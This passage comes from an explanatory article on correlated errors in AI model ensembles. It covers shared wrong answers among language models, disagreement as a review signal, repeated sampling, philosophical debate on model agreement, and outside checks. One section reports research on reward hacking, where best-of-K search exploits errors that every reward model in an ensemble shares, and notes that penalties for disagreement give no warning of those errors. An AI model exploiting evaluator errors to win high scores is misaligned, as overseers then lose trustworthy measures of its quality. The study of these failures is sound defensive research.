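|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

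Two models were more likely to share errors if they came from the same company, had the same architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even after accounting for these similarities. One pair from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

Errors in the answer key may explain part of this, because accurate models would all be marked wrong for giving the right answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of its ten hardest questions had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

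In a test of 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions, when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. Shared errors only partly explain this gap, because the vote also included much weaker models, the worst with an accuracy of 57.7%. The vote still did much better than the models' average accuracy of about 75%.

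Disagreement, used as a warning signal, did better than the vote. All 15 models were right on 95 questions and all were wrong on only 5. If an agent had used the best model's answer only when all 15 agreed, it would have avoided at least 24 of that model's 29 errors. But it would also have abstained on about two-thirds of the questions, and the best model answered nearly nine in ten of those correctly.

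A large ensemble may provide only a few independent votes. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) analyzed 17 models from eight families, all of which answer questions about images. Errors had an average correlation of 0.67 within a family and 0.53 between families. Bugaud estimated from the pattern of correlations that the 17 models were equivalent to only 2.86 independent voters. Yet on the main benchmark, all 17 were wrong on just 1.1% of questions. A high correlation between pairs therefore doesn't imply that the whole ensemble often fails at once.

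In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found a mean correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. This figure overstates how much the models share mistakes, because Spiro defines error as the predicted probability minus the outcome (0 or 1), and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who gave every question a probability of 50% would have an error correlation of 1, even on fair coin tosses, where 50% is the correct forecast. Better evidence of a shared mistake is that all three models overestimated the probability of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Averaging their forecasts would still leave a bias of 11 points.

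In *Harnessing Disagreement*, McDonnell, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested disagreement as a trigger for human review, which is how an agent would use it. Two models rated the severity of 82,332 records of network traffic. One was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and the other copied the labels of the most similar past records. Each was wrong on just under 20% of the records, and both were wrong on 13.4%, compared with the 3.8% expected if their errors had been independent.

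The models agreed on 57.2% of the system's errors, so reviewing only their disagreements would have missed most errors. The disagreements were still well worth reviewing, because the paper's counts imply that the system was wrong on 64% of the records where the models disagreed and on 14% of those where they agreed. McDonnell and colleagues also report that the models agreed on 90.6% of the dangerous errors, in which the system underestimated the severity. That share is high partly because the system chose the more severe rating whenever the models disagreed, which removed most dangerous errors from those records.

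When the researchers made the random forest larger and changed its input features, its accuracy rose by half a percentage point. Disagreement fell from 15.3% to 13.8% of records, and the share of errors that occurred when the models agreed rose from 55.5% to 57.2%. These changes are small, but they fit the pattern that Kim and colleagues found in language models. On hospital records, the models disagreed 45% of the time, and only 39% of errors occurred when they agreed.

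### Asking the same model again

A low-compute substitute for an ensemble is to ask one language model the same question several times. The answers vary because the model picks its words partly at random, so their disagreement measures that randomness, not whether the answer it gives most often is right.

Taking the majority of repeated samples favors the answer a model gives most often, whether that answer is right or wrong. If a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, the majority of five samples is right 68% of the time. If a misconception leads it to give the same wrong answer to another question 90% of the time, the majority is wrong 99% of the time, and all five samples agree on the wrong answer 59% of the time.

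Raising the randomness may not help much. Wu and colleagues (2024), cited by Kim and colleagues, found that a language model's code was less varied than the code it had learned from, even when they changed the prompt or the temperature. This is only indirect evidence that a model's mistakes persist across samples, because the finding is about variety rather than errors. Even if a higher temperature made the model disagree with itself more, it would also do so on questions the model answers correctly.

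### When does agreement support a claim?

Scientists also compare models that share assumptions, and philosophers dispute what their agreement proves. The biologist Richard Levins argued in 1966 that a result deserves more trust if several models with different simplifications lead to it. Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober replied in 1993 that this inference is secure if we know that one of the models is true, which is a form of the realizability assumption. They added that models known to be false may agree because of something they share.

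Parker (2011), in *When Climate Models Agree*, examined three arguments: that agreement among climate models makes a prediction likely to be true, that it should significantly increase scientists' confidence, and that it makes their evidence more secure. She concluded that none of them worked for the interesting predictions of the climate models of the time. *Robustness of Climate Models* explains that one reason is that agreement may come from systemic error.

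Corey Dethier argues that the problem lies with agreement rather than with the models, so other ways of using the models should be more informative. Other philosophers hold that agreement can be evidence when separate observations support the models' shared assumptions.

Probability theory gives a way to measure how much agreement is worth:

odds of being right, given agreement = odds before × P(agree if right) / P(agree if wrong)

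Agreement is strong evidence that an answer is right only if the models would probably have disagreed had it been wrong. We can calculate the ratio for three of the studies above and for the earlier test on bearing faults.

| Test | Agree if right | Agree if wrong | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of the 27 anti-missile programs | 99.9% | at most 1.8% | at least 54 |
| Three models of bearing faults | 50% | 14% | 3.6 |
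| Fifteen language models on Colombian law (answers of the best model) | 34% | at most 17% | about 2 or more |
| Two models of network traffic | 94% | 57% | 1.6 |

Depending on the ratio, agreement can be overwhelming evidence or almost none. Engineers can calculate the ratio only if they have correct answers for the same kind of data. The robot's models agree about both wet floors and ice, so the ratio is 1 and their agreement doesn't help tell the two apart.

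### Searching for a high score

Shared errors do more damage when optimization exploits them. Developers often train a reward model on people's judgments to score a language model's responses, then train the language model to get high scores. Reward hacking occurs when responses score highly because of the reward model's errors rather than their own quality. Using several reward models is a natural defense, because a response would have to exploit errors in most of them.

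Suppose a system generates K responses to one prompt and returns the one with the highest average score. That response may be good, or its average error may be unusually high. Individual errors largely cancel in the average, so the errors that help a response win are mostly shared ones. If extreme errors are no more common than in a normal distribution, Afrin and Shihab prove that the winning score overstates the response's quality by at most

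√(2(C + U/J) ln K)

on average. The table evaluates this for C = U = 0.5, in units of one evaluator's standard deviation.

| Evaluators | Limit for 32 responses | Limit for 1,024 responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 3.7 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| unlimited | 1.9 | 2.6 |

In this example, searching 1,024 responses can exploit an ensemble of unlimited size as much as searching 32 can exploit a single evaluator.

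Disagreement may give no warning of a shared error. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the models are interchangeable, the error of the average score is independent of the disagreement. The models then disagree no more about the winning response than about a typical one, however much its score overstates its quality. Subtracting a penalty for disagreement, as some offline planners do, removes candidates with large errors specific to individual models but keeps those that every model overrates.

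The experiments show that ensembles help but don't solve the problem. Afrin and Shihab cite two 2023 studies, by Coste and colleagues and by Eisenstein and colleagues, which found that ensembles of reward models often reduce reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that every member scored some kinds of bad response too highly. Ensembles did better when their members already differed before being trained to score responses than when they differed only in that training.

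In their own test, Afrin and Shihab used five evaluators to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. Together, the five chose a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems, compared with an average of 7.2% for single evaluators, and their scores overstated quality less. But about 37% of the problems had a correct answer among the 32. No other way of combining the scores, including a penalty for disagreement, was clearly better than a plain average. This is a weak test of such rules, because the small model that wrote the answers was right only 3% of the time.

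### Training models to differ

Engineers can try to expose a shared error by training models to disagree. DivDis and D-BAT, two methods from 2022, train several models to fit the same labeled data but give different answers on unlabeled data from a new setting.

In the tank parable, brightness was enough to separate the training photographs, so ordinary training could lead every member of an ensemble to rely on it. If the unlabeled photographs include Soviet tanks under clouds and two models are required to differ on them, one could use brightness and the other the shape of the tank. DivDis then uses a few labels from the new setting to choose between the models.

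Rewarding disagreement on the training data made large networks less accurate without improving the ensemble. When disagreement is rewarded on the new data instead, the models can differ without contradicting any label they have seen. But if the new inputs closely resemble the old ones, rewarding disagreement can still make a model wrong about inputs it would otherwise get right, and the agent then gets false alarms.

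These methods look for disagreement on new inputs, as Rejectron does, but lack its guarantee. Two or three trained models may disagree about something irrelevant and still share the error that matters. If images of ice are identical to images of wet floors, these methods can't reveal the models' error on ice.

### Mixing different kinds of model

Choosing models from different developers only partly reduces shared errors. In the regression by Kim and colleagues, when two HuggingFace models of average accuracy are both wrong, they choose the same answer about 54% of the time if they share a company and architecture, and about 40% if they share neither. Wrong answers chosen at random would match only 13% of the time.

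The formula for the worth of correlated members gives a similar picture for Bugaud's image models. With a correlation of 0.67, any number of models from one family are worth at most 1.5 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.53, any number from different families are worth at most 1.9. (Bugaud's estimate of 2.86 uses a different definition, but it leads to the same conclusion that most of the 17 models were redundant.)

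Another drawback of giving each family one vote is that weak families count as much as strong ones. On the main image benchmark, the best model was right and the majority was wrong on only 2.5% of questions, and this rule corrected the majority's answer on 26% of those. On the much larger group of questions that both the best model and the majority had answered correctly, accuracy fell by 1.5 points, which canceled the gain. Bugaud's more careful weighting, which also considered each family's quality, improved accuracy by 0.17 to 0.31 points on the three benchmarks.

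A different learning method may not produce different errors either. McDonnell and colleagues replaced one of their two models with a support vector machine. The new model disagreed more with the remaining one on network traffic and made the system safer, but it agreed more on hospital records and did not help there. The two original models already used very different methods, but they learned from the same features of the same data.

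Giving the models different information addresses the cause of the shared error more directly. If the robot added a model that used a thermometer, the models would no longer all be unable to recognize ice. The camera models would predict a grip of 0.5 and the thermometer model might predict 0.1, so the ensemble would disagree. The earlier test on bearing faults gives some support for this approach, because models that used different descriptions of the vibrations disagreed far more often after the data changed.

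### Checking against an outside measurement

An outside measurement can reveal a shared error directly, but the measurement has errors too. Suppose the engineers check the robot's three models with a friction gauge whose random error has a standard deviation of 0.05. Even perfect models would seem to share an error with that standard deviation, because the gauge's error enters every comparison. Afrin and Shihab show that a second gauge with independent errors solves this problem. The engineers calculate the models' apparent errors against each gauge and measure how the two sets vary together. The gauges' errors cancel on average, leaving only the models' real errors.

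Another AI model is a doubtful substitute for such a gauge. Kim and colleagues found that a language model judging others overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. Afrin and Shihab compared two evaluators from different model families as possible gauges. The evaluators' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so engineers would draw different conclusions about the same ensemble depending on which evaluator they used.

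A KWIK learner asks for the correct answer only when its rules disagree, so it never gets the answers that would expose a shared error. Where people or instruments can supply correct answers, checking a random sample of the inputs on which the models agree can reveal such errors. In the network study, the system was wrong on about 14% of the records on which the models agreed, so 21 random checks would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

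Rarer errors take many more checks to find. If the models are unanimous and wrong on one input in 10,000, it takes about 30,000 checks to have a 95% chance of finding a single case. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails on fewer than one input in a billion, engineers would need about three billion tests without a failure. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that statistical tests cannot establish reliability this high, and that experiments cannot justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently at such low failure rates.
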